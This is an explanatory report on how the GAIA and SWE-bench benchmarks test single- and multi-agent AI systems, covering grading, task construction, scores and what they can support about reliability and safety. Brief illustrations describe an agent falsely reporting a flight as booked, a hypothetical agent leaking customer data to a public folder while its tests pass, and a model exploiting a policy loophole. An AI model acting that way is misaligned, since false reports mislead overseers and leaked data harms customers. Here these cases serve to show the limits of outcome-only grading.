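# GAIA and SWE-bench as tests of multi-agent AI systems: what they measure and what they can support about reliability and safety

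## Models, scaffolds, multi-agent systems and scores

GAIA and SWE-bench, both released in 2023, are benchmarks for AI agents. Each is a fixed collection of tasks with a set way of grading the results. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects, and an agent has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. AI companies quote scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare agent designs, including those in which several agents work on one task.

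A score on either benchmark is the percentage of tasks passed. People often draw broader conclusions from it, for instance that a system is dependable or harmless, or that a team of agents outperforms a single agent. Whether the score supports any of these conclusions depends on what was tested, which always includes more than a language model.

### The parts of an agent

A model here is the trained language model alone. It takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a web page or run a program. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how developers let a model use tools. The prompt lists the available tools and explains how to call them. When the model writes a call in the right format, the surrounding software runs the tool and can put the result into the model's next prompt. The software that supplies the prompts,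 tools, memory and loop of actions is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness.

An agent is a model and a scaffold that together act in steps on an environment, such as a web browser or a folder of code. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and scaffold working together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that not every program that contains a model is an agent. For example, a program that sends each incoming email to a model and files the summary is not an agent, because it follows a plan its programmer fixed in advance.

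*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h<sub>t</sub>*, which begins with the task description. The model produces an action from this history, *a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*h<sub>t</sub>*), where π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The environment returns an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>* = E(*a<sub>t</sub>*). The scaffold then appends the action and the observation to the history, *h<sub>t+1</sub>* = *h<sub>t</sub>* ⊕ (*a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*), and the next step begins.

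An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it wrote, did and received during one attempt. The model's input may not include the whole trajectory, because the model can accept only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Starace (2026) ran into this limit in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, an experiment with three scaffolds and five models. When rerunning failed attempts, Starace capped the input at 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and dropped the oldest tool results first.

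### One attempt, from prompt to grade

Here is an invented question in the style of GAIA: "The attached spreadsheet lists the ferries on a route. How many of those built before 1990 are still in service?" The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the question and the file's location. The model writes a few lines of Python to open the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs the code and adds the output to the history. The output lists forty ferries with their build years, but doesn't show which are still in service. The model then writes a search query for the oldest ferry, the scaffold returns a list of pages, and the model writes a request to open one. That page is ten years out of date, so the model writes another query.

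Perhaps twenty-five calls later, the model gives its final answer, "7". The scaffold passes this to the grader, a small program that compares it with the correct answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions. A SWE-bench attempt runs in much the same way until the end, when the agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) and the grader runs the project's tests on the patched program.

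GAIA and SWE-bench both score the end product. Mistakes along the way don't lower the score if the end product is correct, so an agent that guessed the right answer without opening a task's spreadsheet would score the same as one that checked every entry. The result also depends on which end product is graded. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that checked only the agent's final message would pass it.

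### What counts as multi-agent

In a multi-agent scaffold, two or more roles with separate prompts or contexts exchange messages to complete one task. A role here is a part that involves some decisions about how the work proceeds, such as planner, searcher or reviewer, and its context is the text the model receives while playing that part. A practical test is whether text written in one role appears in another role's prompt. The same model can play every role.

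Other authors use different definitions. Weber reports that some writers use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tool use, an ability to plan, or some control over the order of steps. Kim and colleagues call a system single-agent if one instance of a model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential reasoning loop, however many tools it uses. Four common arrangements show where these definitions differ.

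**One model as planner, worker and reviewer.** If a single prompt tells the model to plan, do the work and then check it in one conversation, the result is a single agent. Kim and colleagues also classify this kind of self-reflection as single-agent. If the scaffold gives each role its own instructions and passes text between them, the system counts as multi-agent, even though every role uses the same model. One of Starace's scaffolds, which Starace calls multi-agent, has a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces with tools, and a rater that accepts the result or asks for revision. Anthropic likewise describes a planner, generator and evaluator for long coding jobs as a "three-agent architecture". *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) describes two standard ways to build a multi-agent system, which are to give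 one shared model different prompts or to use a different model for each agent.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) raises a serious objection to counting a workflow as multi-agent when every role runs on the same base model. At each step, such a workflow picks a role and gives the model that role's prompt and the history so far. A single agent can do the same in one conversation by switching to the same prompt at each step. If the history and sampling settings are also the same, the model receives identical input at every step, so each possible output, and therefore each possible transcript, has the same probability in both setups. On this argument, "three agents" and "one agent switching between three roles" describe the same process.

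The argument is sound under its conditions, the most important of which is the one about history. If the reviewer gets the finished patch without the worker's reasoning, that reasoning cannot influence the review. A single agent can imitate this only if the scaffold hides the reasoning at the review step, which splits the "one conversation" into two separate contexts. The definition used here therefore depends on prompts and contexts, not on the number of models.

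Scaffolds in which one role passes text to another only once, with nothing passed back, are harder to classify. In another of Starace's scaffolds, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that includes the plan. This scaffold narrowly meets the definition above, though Starace calls only the planner-actor-rater design multi-agent. But *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), which sorts the public entries by architecture, classifies AutoCodeRover as multi-agent, and it also has two stages, one to find the relevant code and one to write the patch.

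**A lead agent that starts sub-agents** is the least disputed case of a multi-agent system. Anthropic defines such a system as several models using tools in a loop and working together, a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval. In the company's Research feature, a lead agent plans the work and delegates parts of it to sub-agents that run in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context window and returns a condensed result. Weber finds that the coding agents of four major providers now share this architecture. A product that its users think of as one agent may therefore be a multi-agent system, even on tasks where it starts no sub-agents.

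When several models answer the same question separately and a program picks the most common answer, the process is repeated sampling. It falls outside the definition of a multi-agent system used here because no model reads another's attempt. Kim and colleagues include a similar design, an "independent" architecture in which agents send their outputs to an aggregator but never to one another. They have a good experimental reason, since the design separates the benefit of making more attempts from the benefit of communication. Martinez and Franch also count SIMA, a SWE-bench entry built on sampling and majority voting, as multi-agent, although its developer also tried variants that linked the agents in company-style hierarchies.

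A scaffold counts as multi-agent when another model reads the candidates and chooses among them, because text then passes from one role to another. For example, one submission from TRAE, ByteDance's coding product, used OpenAI's o1 to select among patches by three other models. Labels differ even for systems of this kind. Martinez and Franch classify DARS as a single agent, although it uses a reviewer model to score candidate patches.

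**A single agent that calls another model as a tool** does not count as a multi-agent system. An agent working on a question about a photograph might send the picture to a second model and get back a caption. The second model has its own prompt but no control over how the work proceeds, and the agent uses it much as it would use a calculator. On Weber's deliberately minimal definition, the captioning model is an agent, because it takes a prompt and returns a response. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) takes a narrower view and describes many "agentic" systems as closer to single-agent prompts that call tools or other models in sequence. The boundary is gradual. If the second model had a search tool and were asked to find out where the photograph was taken, it would be a sub-agent.

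Much of this disagreement comes from whether people count models, prompts, contexts or loops. Some of it is older than language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the expectation in classic research on multi-agent systems that an agent has autonomy, meaning control over its own actions and internal state, and the social ability to deal with other agents. It also reports the argument that many current systems fall short because developers typically tune language models to answer users, not to interact with one another. By that standard, a lead agent with a dozen sub-agents might not count as a multi-agent system.

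How systems are labelled affects what a leaderboard appears to show. Martinez and Franch found 99 entries up to July 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. Their groups add up to 24 multi-agent entries, 45 single-agent entries, 14 with no agent and 16 they could not classify. Because the multi-agent group is so small, reclassifying a handful of relays and voting schemes could change which kind of system looks better.

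### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions. A safety claim is a claim that a system will not or cannot cause a given harm under stated conditions. A capable system may succeed only some of the time, and one that succeeds consistently may still cause harm.

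Suppose a company uses an agent to repair its billing software. The engineers give it the same bug ten times, each time with a clean copy of the code, and it produces a working fix four times. The agent can make the repair, but not reliably. If each run independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.4³, or about 6%. Now suppose that in two of the four successful runs, the agent copied the customer database to a public folder to get realistic test data. The billing tests still pass, so the grader records four successes, the same as for an agent that left the customer data alone.

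Capability, reliability and safety each need different evidence. One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, provided it had not seen the answer beforehand. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better scaffold or a second attempt might have succeeded. Showing reliability takes repeated runs, and the choice of metric matters because pass@k measures whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k measures whether all of them do. Anthropic describes how a set of tasks can move from testing capability ("Can we do this at all?") to testing reliability ("Can we still do this reliably?") as agents improve. Assessing safety requires naming a harm and then looking for it in the trajectory or in the state of the environment afterwards. Neither a high nor a low success rate can replace that check, although an agent that refuses every task will score zero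 without leaking any information.

People can judge the same run differently, and the score alone doesn't settle who is right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, on a simulated customer-service benchmark, handled a flight-booking request by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer than the expected one. An airline might well have considered it a breach of the rules.

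### Why these two benchmarks became common ground

Kim and colleagues point out that evaluations of multi-agent systems have largely used problems a model can answer in one go. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, performance rises with the number of agents and reaches 89% with five, because voting removes individual mistakes. But in longer work, where each step builds on the last, an early mistake tends to spread. A fair test of coordination therefore needs tasks in which later actions depend on earlier findings, important information is hidden at the start, and the agent has to change its approach as it learns more. Kim and colleagues give SWE-bench as one example, but note that stronger models may one day solve such tasks in a single pass. Similarly, Starace chose GAIA because its tasks require an agent loop.

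Automatic grading made the comparisons easy to repeat. GAIA's official scorer and SWE-bench's tests grade every submission by the same rules, without a human or model judge. Starace ran 15 combinations of model and scaffold and graded all of the nearly 6,000 completed attempts with the same unmodified program.

The benchmarks also leave the choice of architecture open. Martinez and Franch found entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards ranging from fixed pipelines without an agent to teams of agents that decide how to divide the work. Submitters do not have to explain how they got their results, and 26 of the 178 entries across the two leaderboards in the study came with too little information to classify. A shared benchmark can also favour some architectures over others. According to Anthropic, most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research tasks do, so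 a scaffold built around parallel sub-agents has less to gain on SWE-bench than on research tasks.

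## GAIA: what its questions test

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that almost anyone can understand but that take patience to answer, because the facts are in several places and one mistake makes the answer wrong. By then, language models were passing exams written for specialists, and other benchmark designers had responded by looking for tasks that people find even harder. The paper, by a group from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project, compares its approach to proof of work, in which a computer does a long calculation whose result others can check quickly.

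Every question has a single short answer, which is a number, a few words or a list. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a photograph or a recording. According to NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, a repackaged copy of the 165 questions with public answers, 38 of them have an attachment. NEAR AI also says that about 30% of GAIA questions require understanding images, audio or video, and about 76% require web browsing. Because so many require browsing, the company warns that scores mostly reflect whether an agent's search and page-fetching tools work.

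### A sample question, step by step

Mialon and colleagues print one sample question for each of GAIA's three levels of difficulty. The Level 3 sample starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom appears much smaller. The agent has to find the NASA astronaut group to which the smaller one belonged. It then has to name the member of that group who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and give that time in minutes. One way to get there is:

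1. Find the picture for that date, which takes web browsing.
2. See which astronaut looks smaller and work out who it is, which takes image understanding as well as reading.
3. Find that person's astronaut group. This is another search, and the agent can't write the query until it has finished step 2.
4. Collect the time in space of every member of the group, which takes more browsing and attention to the cut-off date.
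5. Drop the members who never flew, pick the smallest total and convert it to minutes, which takes reasoning and arithmetic.
6. Write the surname and the number in the required format, which takes careful instruction-following.

The reference answer is "White; 5876". An agent that picks the wrong astronaut in step 2 can still score zero even if it does every later step perfectly. Kim and colleagues want a test of coordination to include early mistakes that spread in this way.

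An agent can also skip steps. If the model learned during training who belonged to which group, it doesn't need the search. In 2023, models without tools answered some questions for which people had used a browser, mostly by drawing on facts from their training data. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent has every ability on the list.

### How the questions were written and sorted

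Mialon and colleagues wrote a first set of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, who wrote more. The instructions asked for questions with a definite source, such as a Wikipedia page, and an answer that would not change over time. They also required that the answer not appear in plain text on the internet, so that a single search could not find it. Each writer recorded the steps, the tools and the time needed to answer.

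Those records determine each question's level. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and combine several tools, while Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. The GAIA paper calls these definitions loose. Its sample Level 1 question, which asks for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial on acne patients, took the annotator eight steps, all in a web browser. Level 1 also contains many of the logic puzzles, including one about a dismantled Rubik's cube that GPT-4 got wrong. The levels therefore reflect how much looking-up a question takes more than how hard it is to reason through.

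Two other annotators then answered each draft question independently. A draft passed if both agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 drafts, 68% were good as written. The rate was 75% at Level 1 but only 47% at Level 3, because a question that depends on a longer chain of facts is more likely to be ambiguous. A question about a web page, for example, is ambiguous if the page has changed and the question doesn't specify a version. The team repaired or removed the failed drafts. It estimates that writing and checking each question, including any repairs, took two hours of annotators' time, but concedes that "possible ambiguities remain".

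### How the grader decides

Under a standing instruction, the agent must finish with a line containing only its final answer, in as few words as possible. The official scorer, published by Hugging Face, compares that answer with the reference answer. If the reference is a number, the scorer strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and requires exactly the same number. If the reference is text, the scorer ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization, so "sea gull" matches "seagull". If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats both answers as lists, which must have the same length and match item by item.

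The astronaut question shows how literal the scoring is. The question requires commas as thousands separators, so an agent that follows this instruction would write "White; 5,876". The scorer splits lists at both commas and semicolons and would split this answer into three items. The reference answer, as printed in the paper, has two items, so the agent's answer would score zero.

The scorer also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. One question in the paper asks in which city a collection of Vietnamese insect specimens ended up. GPT-4, running without web access, responded that it could not look this up and gave "Unable to provide" as its final answer. It scored zero, as it would have for inventing a city, although an invented city would be much worse for someone relying on the answer.

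### What the design leaves out

Mialon and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. They write, "In its current form, GAIA does not evaluate the trace leading to the answer." Their reasons are that different paths can lead to the right answer and that they saw no simple way to grade them. They also chose to evaluate the system as a whole rather than attribute errors to its parts. This keeps the benchmark neutral between architectures, but it makes the score less informative about a multi-agent scaffold. If a planner, a searcher and a reviewer together answer 70% of the questions correctly, readers can't tell from the score which role caused the failures on the other 30%.

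GAIA's questions never require an agent to do more on a website than click. They leave out tasks such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, so that test runs don't spam real sites. An agent that only looks things up has little occasion to delete the wrong file or message the wrong person, so its GAIA score is very weak evidence of how safely it would behave with permission to change things. A successor described in Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* runs agents through scenarios instead.

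All the questions are in standard English, and many depend on English web pages. The GAIA paper calls this "a big limitation" and notes that about 80% of the world's people do not speak English. It adds that GAIA "should not be seen as an absolute general proof" of assistants' success.

Mialon and colleagues' last reservation is that the questions include details people rarely supply, in order to guarantee a single correct answer. The Level 2 sample shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020", as a signed percentage with one decimal place. A real user would more likely ask whether this is proper ice cream. A good assistant would have to choose a standard and say which one it chose, or ask what the user meant. GAIA doesn't test this behaviour, which Mialon and colleagues left for future work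 because it is difficult to grade factually.

### The validation set and the test set

GAIA has a validation set and a test set. The validation set comes with its answers, and developers use it to check their agents while building them. The test set's answers are private, so developers have to submit their agents' responses to the official leaderboard for grading. The paper lists 166 validation questions and 300 test questions. The dataset in circulation has 165 validation questions, and CustomGPT.ai, the company behind the top entry of June 2026, puts the test set at 301 in its announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). Both versions total 466 questions.

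The GAIA paper gives the number of questions at each level for the whole benchmark. The level scores in *GAIA Benchmark*, a set of results from Princeton University's HAL team, are consistent with a validation set of 53 Level 1, 86 Level 2 and 26 Level 3 questions. Subtracting these from the paper's totals gives the number of test set questions at each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
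|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Test set | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |
| Whole benchmark | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |

Each question counts for about 0.6 percentage points of the overall score on the validation set and 0.3 on the test set. Each Level 3 question in the validation set counts for almost four percentage points of the Level 3 score.

A "GAIA score" can come from the validation set or the test set, and the two aren't interchangeable. Three systems from 2024 appear in both the validation results that Hugging Face published and the test results that Walker, in *GAIA (General AI Assistants)*, collected from the official data. Microsoft's multi-agent entry, built with AutoGen, scored 39% on validation and 32% on the test. FRIDAY, an agent by OS-Copilot, scored 35% and 24%, and Hugging Face's agent scored 44% and 33%. The mix of difficulty levels is nearly the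 same in both sets, so it can't explain gaps of seven to eleven points. The test questions may be harder, or the developers may have tuned their agents to the validation questions, whose answers they could see.

Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard, explaining in *GAIA Leaderboard* only that it was "no longer informative". Anyone could submit the published answers as an agent's own. Researchers still use the validation set because they can grade it themselves. It is the default in Inspect Evals' *GAIA*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, and the Princeton team also runs its tests on it.

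### From 15% to 93%

GPT-4 scored 15% in 2023 with some human help. Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins (add-on tools) for each question by hand, and they call the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with automatic plugin selection. GPT-4 got 30% of Level 1 questions right, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. Walker gives 30% as the leading score at launch, but that is the Level 1 result alone. AutoGPT, an early agent that ran on GPT-4 and chose its own tools, scored about 5% overall.

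Scores rose quickly once developers built scaffolds for the task. On the validation set, the best result in Hugging Face's records reached 39% in March 2024 and 47% that October, when a multi-agent system by Trase led. OpenAI announced 72.57% for its Deep Research agent in February 2025, according to Red Cell Partners' promotional page *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*. On the test set, an entry from Alibaba Cloud reached 92.36% in March 2026, and one from CustomGPT.ai reached 93.36% (281 of 301 questions) on 3 June. The CustomGPT.ai entry still led when Walker copied the table on 15 July. The closest later submission, made anonymously on 8 July, was one question behind. Hugging Face has updated its results since, most recently on 7 October.

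These are scores for whole systems. Steel.dev (2026), which tracks agent leaderboards, says the top GAIA entries are usually orchestrated agents or ensembles. Hugging Face lists one leading entry as a combination of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two more specialised models. Other entries disclose very little, and Walker cautions that a place on the leaderboard is not an independent audit. The Princeton team, which runs agents itself, got lower scores with models released up to August 2025, the best being 64.85% on the validation set with Claude Opus 4. Newer models and purpose-built scaffolds probably each account for part of the gap to 93%, but no one can separate their effects using the published figures.

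### What it means to reach the human score

The leading entries have now reached the human score of 92%. Mialon and colleagues calculated that score from the annotators who had checked the draft questions, as the share of their answers that were right on the drafts that turned out to be valid. No separate group of people took the test. A draft could be valid only if at least one of its two checkers agreed with the writer, so the human score could not have been below 50%, and questions that both checkers got wrong did not count against it. A score of 92% means that one of the two checkers made a mistake on about one valid draft in six.

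So the figure mostly measures how often a capable person makes a careless mistake on a question already known to be answerable. The annotators were all based in the United States and most had a university degree, so it isn't a score for the average person. People can also do better by working together. If three annotators each had a 92% chance of being right, made their mistakes independently and went with the majority, they would get about 98%. That group is arguably the fairer comparison for a system that combines several models. The developers of such a system can also submit one version after another, whereas each annotator answered once. CustomGPT.ai's version 42 got 277 questions right (92.03%) on 22 May, and its version 44 got 281 right twelve days later.

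Scores this high also raise a doubt about the answer key. *GAIA-Verified* (anivenu, 2026), an independent audit from July 2026, judged 27 of the 165 validation questions defective, mostly because web sources had changed or because the question, read literally, led to a different answer. An agent that gave the true answer every time would miss those 27 and score about 84%. This is one person's audit, and outsiders can't repeat it on the test set because its answers are private. But the same annotators wrote both sets in the same way. If the test set has a similar share of defects, an agent can score 93% only by giving many wrong answers that match the key. In *Leaderboard*, a user named sheebz raised a similar doubt about scores above 90% and asked whether test answers had leaked. The test set may have fewer defects, however, and an agent might sometimes match a wrong answer by misreading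 the question as its writer did.

Even with a perfect answer key, a system that matched the annotators' accuracy would fall short of the full automation that Mialon and colleagues had in mind. They argue that an error rate of 1% instead of zero can be enough to make automation only partial, meaning that a person has to stay involved. The leading system got 20 of 301 questions wrong, so someone still has to check every answer unless the system can identify the wrong ones.

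## SWE-bench: what its repair tasks test

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs a software project's own tests to decide whether an agent's fix works. It uses tests because programmers can fix most bugs in several ways, whereas GAIA needs questions with exactly one right answer. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues wanted tasks closer to real programming than HumanEval's self-contained exercises, so they took them from the records of real projects.

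### From pull request to task

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can open a public issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer who wants to resolve the issue sends a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. A careful programmer also adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

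Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each change, and made a pull request a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the code installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks.

This procedure needs little human work, and researchers can repeat it on newer issues. But it limits the benchmark to popular projects, which tend to have better tests than most, and to repairs for which someone wrote a test.

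### One task, from issue to grade

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue contains a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, the line where it happens (`hit = kern in s`) and the error message, according to which the program used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. An attempt might go like this:

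1. The scaffold gives the agent the text of the issue and the whole SymPy codebase as it stood before the fix.
2. The agent searches for `kernS`, reads the function and sees that some inputs reach the failing line without `kern` ever getting a value.
3. It runs the user's example to confirm the crash, edits the function to handle those inputs and runs the example again.
4. It submits the edit as a patch.
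5. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent was never shown. The fail-to-pass test comes from the original pull request and checks that `kernS` now turns the user's text into the right expression. The regression tests passed before the human fix and after it, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The grader doesn't compare the patch with the reference patch, so an agent can pass with a different repair from the one SymPy's maintainers wrote. But a patch that fixes the crash and breaks one older feature scores zero.

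The median task has 51 regression tests, but only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the other 60%, only one test checks whether the agent has solved the problem in the issue. If that test is too strict or too lenient, the grade can be wrong.

### What a repair exercises

Much of the work in a SWE-bench task is finding the code to change. The agent starts with an issue of about 195 words and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The average reference patch changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, or roughly one line in 13,000.

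Jimenez and colleagues' first experiments show that finding the code to change is only part of the difficulty. They worked without agents. A keyword-search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch from those files in a single attempt. Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when given the files that the human programmer had changed, and 5.9% when those files were also cut down to the code around the human edits. Even then, it failed 94% of the tasks. Some of the failures were clerical. In the keyword-search test, the grader could not apply more than half of Claude 2's patches because they did not fit the code they were meant to change.

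The edit is usually small. The average of 32.8 lines probably overstates the size of a typical patch, because a few very large ones raise it. The largest, at 5,888 lines, adds 2.6 lines to the average by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one such task, from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in a stray line break, and the fix replaces the end marker in two text patterns.

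Parallel sub-agents offer less benefit on SWE-bench than on research tasks, partly because these edits are so small. An agent doesn't have to run code, but one that reproduces the bug and tests its fix is more likely to catch its own mistakes.

### Lite, Verified, Pro and Multilingual

Jimenez and colleagues made **SWE-bench Lite** because the full set was expensive to run and its difficulty might discourage developers of early systems. Lite is deliberately easier, with 300 tasks that are mostly self-contained bug fixes. With keyword search, Claude 2 resolved 3% of Lite and about 2% of the full set.

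OpenAI created **SWE-bench Verified** because it suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were impossible. While using the benchmark to track how well its models could work on their own, it had found tasks with vague issues or with tests that rejected good fixes. It asked 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set, with three developers judging each task separately. If any of the three found a serious fault, OpenAI dropped the task. About 540 tasks remained, and in August 2024 OpenAI chose 500 of them, including as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour. Only 45 were that long, and the reviewers estimated that another 196 would take under 15 minutes, assuming the developer could work out the solution. "Verified" means that people judged the tasks to be fair, not that anyone checks the agents' patches beyond running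 the tests.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released **SWE-bench Pro** in September 2025. Deng and colleagues had two objections to the earlier sets. Too many tasks needed only trivial edits, and the public code they came from was likely to be in the models' training data. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. It leaves out the smallest edits, and its reference patches average 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The tasks fall into three parts:

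| Part of Pro | Tasks | Projects | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale AI only, for later checks on overfitting to the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Scale AI only, though it publishes results |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code, although anyone can still download it.

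Engineers also rewrote Pro's task descriptions and added a list of requirements to each. One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, and asks the agent to add Google Books as a fallback source of information. One requirement is that the program log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns two matches for one book number. When a task's tests call a new function by name, the description gives that name.

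Longer tasks also test whether an agent can keep using its tools productively. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed attempts on the public part by cause, using runs limited to 50 turns and $2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar scores in these runs, 25.9% and 22.7%, but failed in different ways. GPT-5 submitted no patch in 73% of its failures, and the judge attributed nearly all of these to misused tools. Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failures, and half of those patches ran but did not solve the problem. The causes are only approximate because a model assigned them, but the run records show whether an agent submitted a patch.

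A fourth variant, **SWE-bench Multilingual**, extends the method beyond Python. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes it as 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, including Java, Rust and C++.

### What the tasks leave out

Before an agent starts a SWE-bench task, other people have already noticed the problem, described it and decided it is worth solving. In real projects, users and maintainers often discuss at length what a change should do, but a SWE-bench agent has no one to ask. The later variants also remove much of the uncertainty about what is required, since Verified drops vague issues and Pro spells out the requirements.

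When Deng and colleagues removed the details that SWE-bench Pro adds to its task descriptions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The tests still expected particular names and behaviour, so they could reject a sensible solution that the description allowed. The drop therefore doesn't measure how badly models handle vague requests. Measuring that would require a grader that accepts any reasonable interpretation of the request, or a simulated user who answers questions.

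The tasks also involve little design. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 larger change requests, whose median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 67.3% including partial credit, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, which explains some of the gap between these scores and those on SWE-bench. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses 20 even larger projects, on which agents process an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The best coding agents solve fewer than 30% of the projects.

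A larger codebase doesn't seem to be an obstacle in itself. The data company Snowflake built a similar benchmark from 65 of its own pull requests, nearly all from a codebase with 63,000 source files, mostly in Java and C++. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries. Changes involving both Java and C++ were harder, with 55% of attempts succeeding against 80% for Java alone. The original SWE-bench, Lite and Verified can't test for this weakness because all their projects are in Python.

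A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes the tests. If an agent pastes the same ten lines into five files, the tests can pass, but the next programmer will have to correct those lines in five places. Deng and colleagues list readability, maintainability, security and speed among the qualities that future benchmarks should grade. They also propose tasks in which several agents, or agents and people, must coordinate through code reviews and conflicting changes. SWE-bench tasks don't require any of this, so a multi-agent scaffold's score is little evidence of how well its agents would work with colleagues. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* now tests some of the missing skills separately. It covers explaining how a codebase works, writing tests and restructuring code without changing what it does. The best models fully answered about 30% of the questions about how a codebase works.

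Security needs its own tests too, because code can do what the user asked and still let an attacker in. Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, tested 18 models on programming tasks chosen to elicit four common kinds of vulnerability. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reported that 38% of the results were vulnerable, although the code nearly always worked. Veracode has an interest in high figures, and models may write vulnerable code less often on ordinary tasks. Still, the result shows that insecure code can pass functional tests like SWE-bench's.

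### Scores since 2023

Scores rose from 1.96% to above 80% in about two years, though on different sets of tasks. In November 2025, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5 With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* reported that Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 80% on Verified. Its score of 80.9% was still the highest in OpenAI's February 2026 review. R&D World (2026) compares developers' own figures, which were higher by June 2026. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, gives the first scores on Pro.

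| Date | Set | System | Resolve rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full | Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Full | Best leaderboard entry | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Lite | Best leaderboard entry | 43% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | NDTV Profit |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |
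| September 2025 | Pro, public part | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale AI |
| June 2026 | Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | R&D World |

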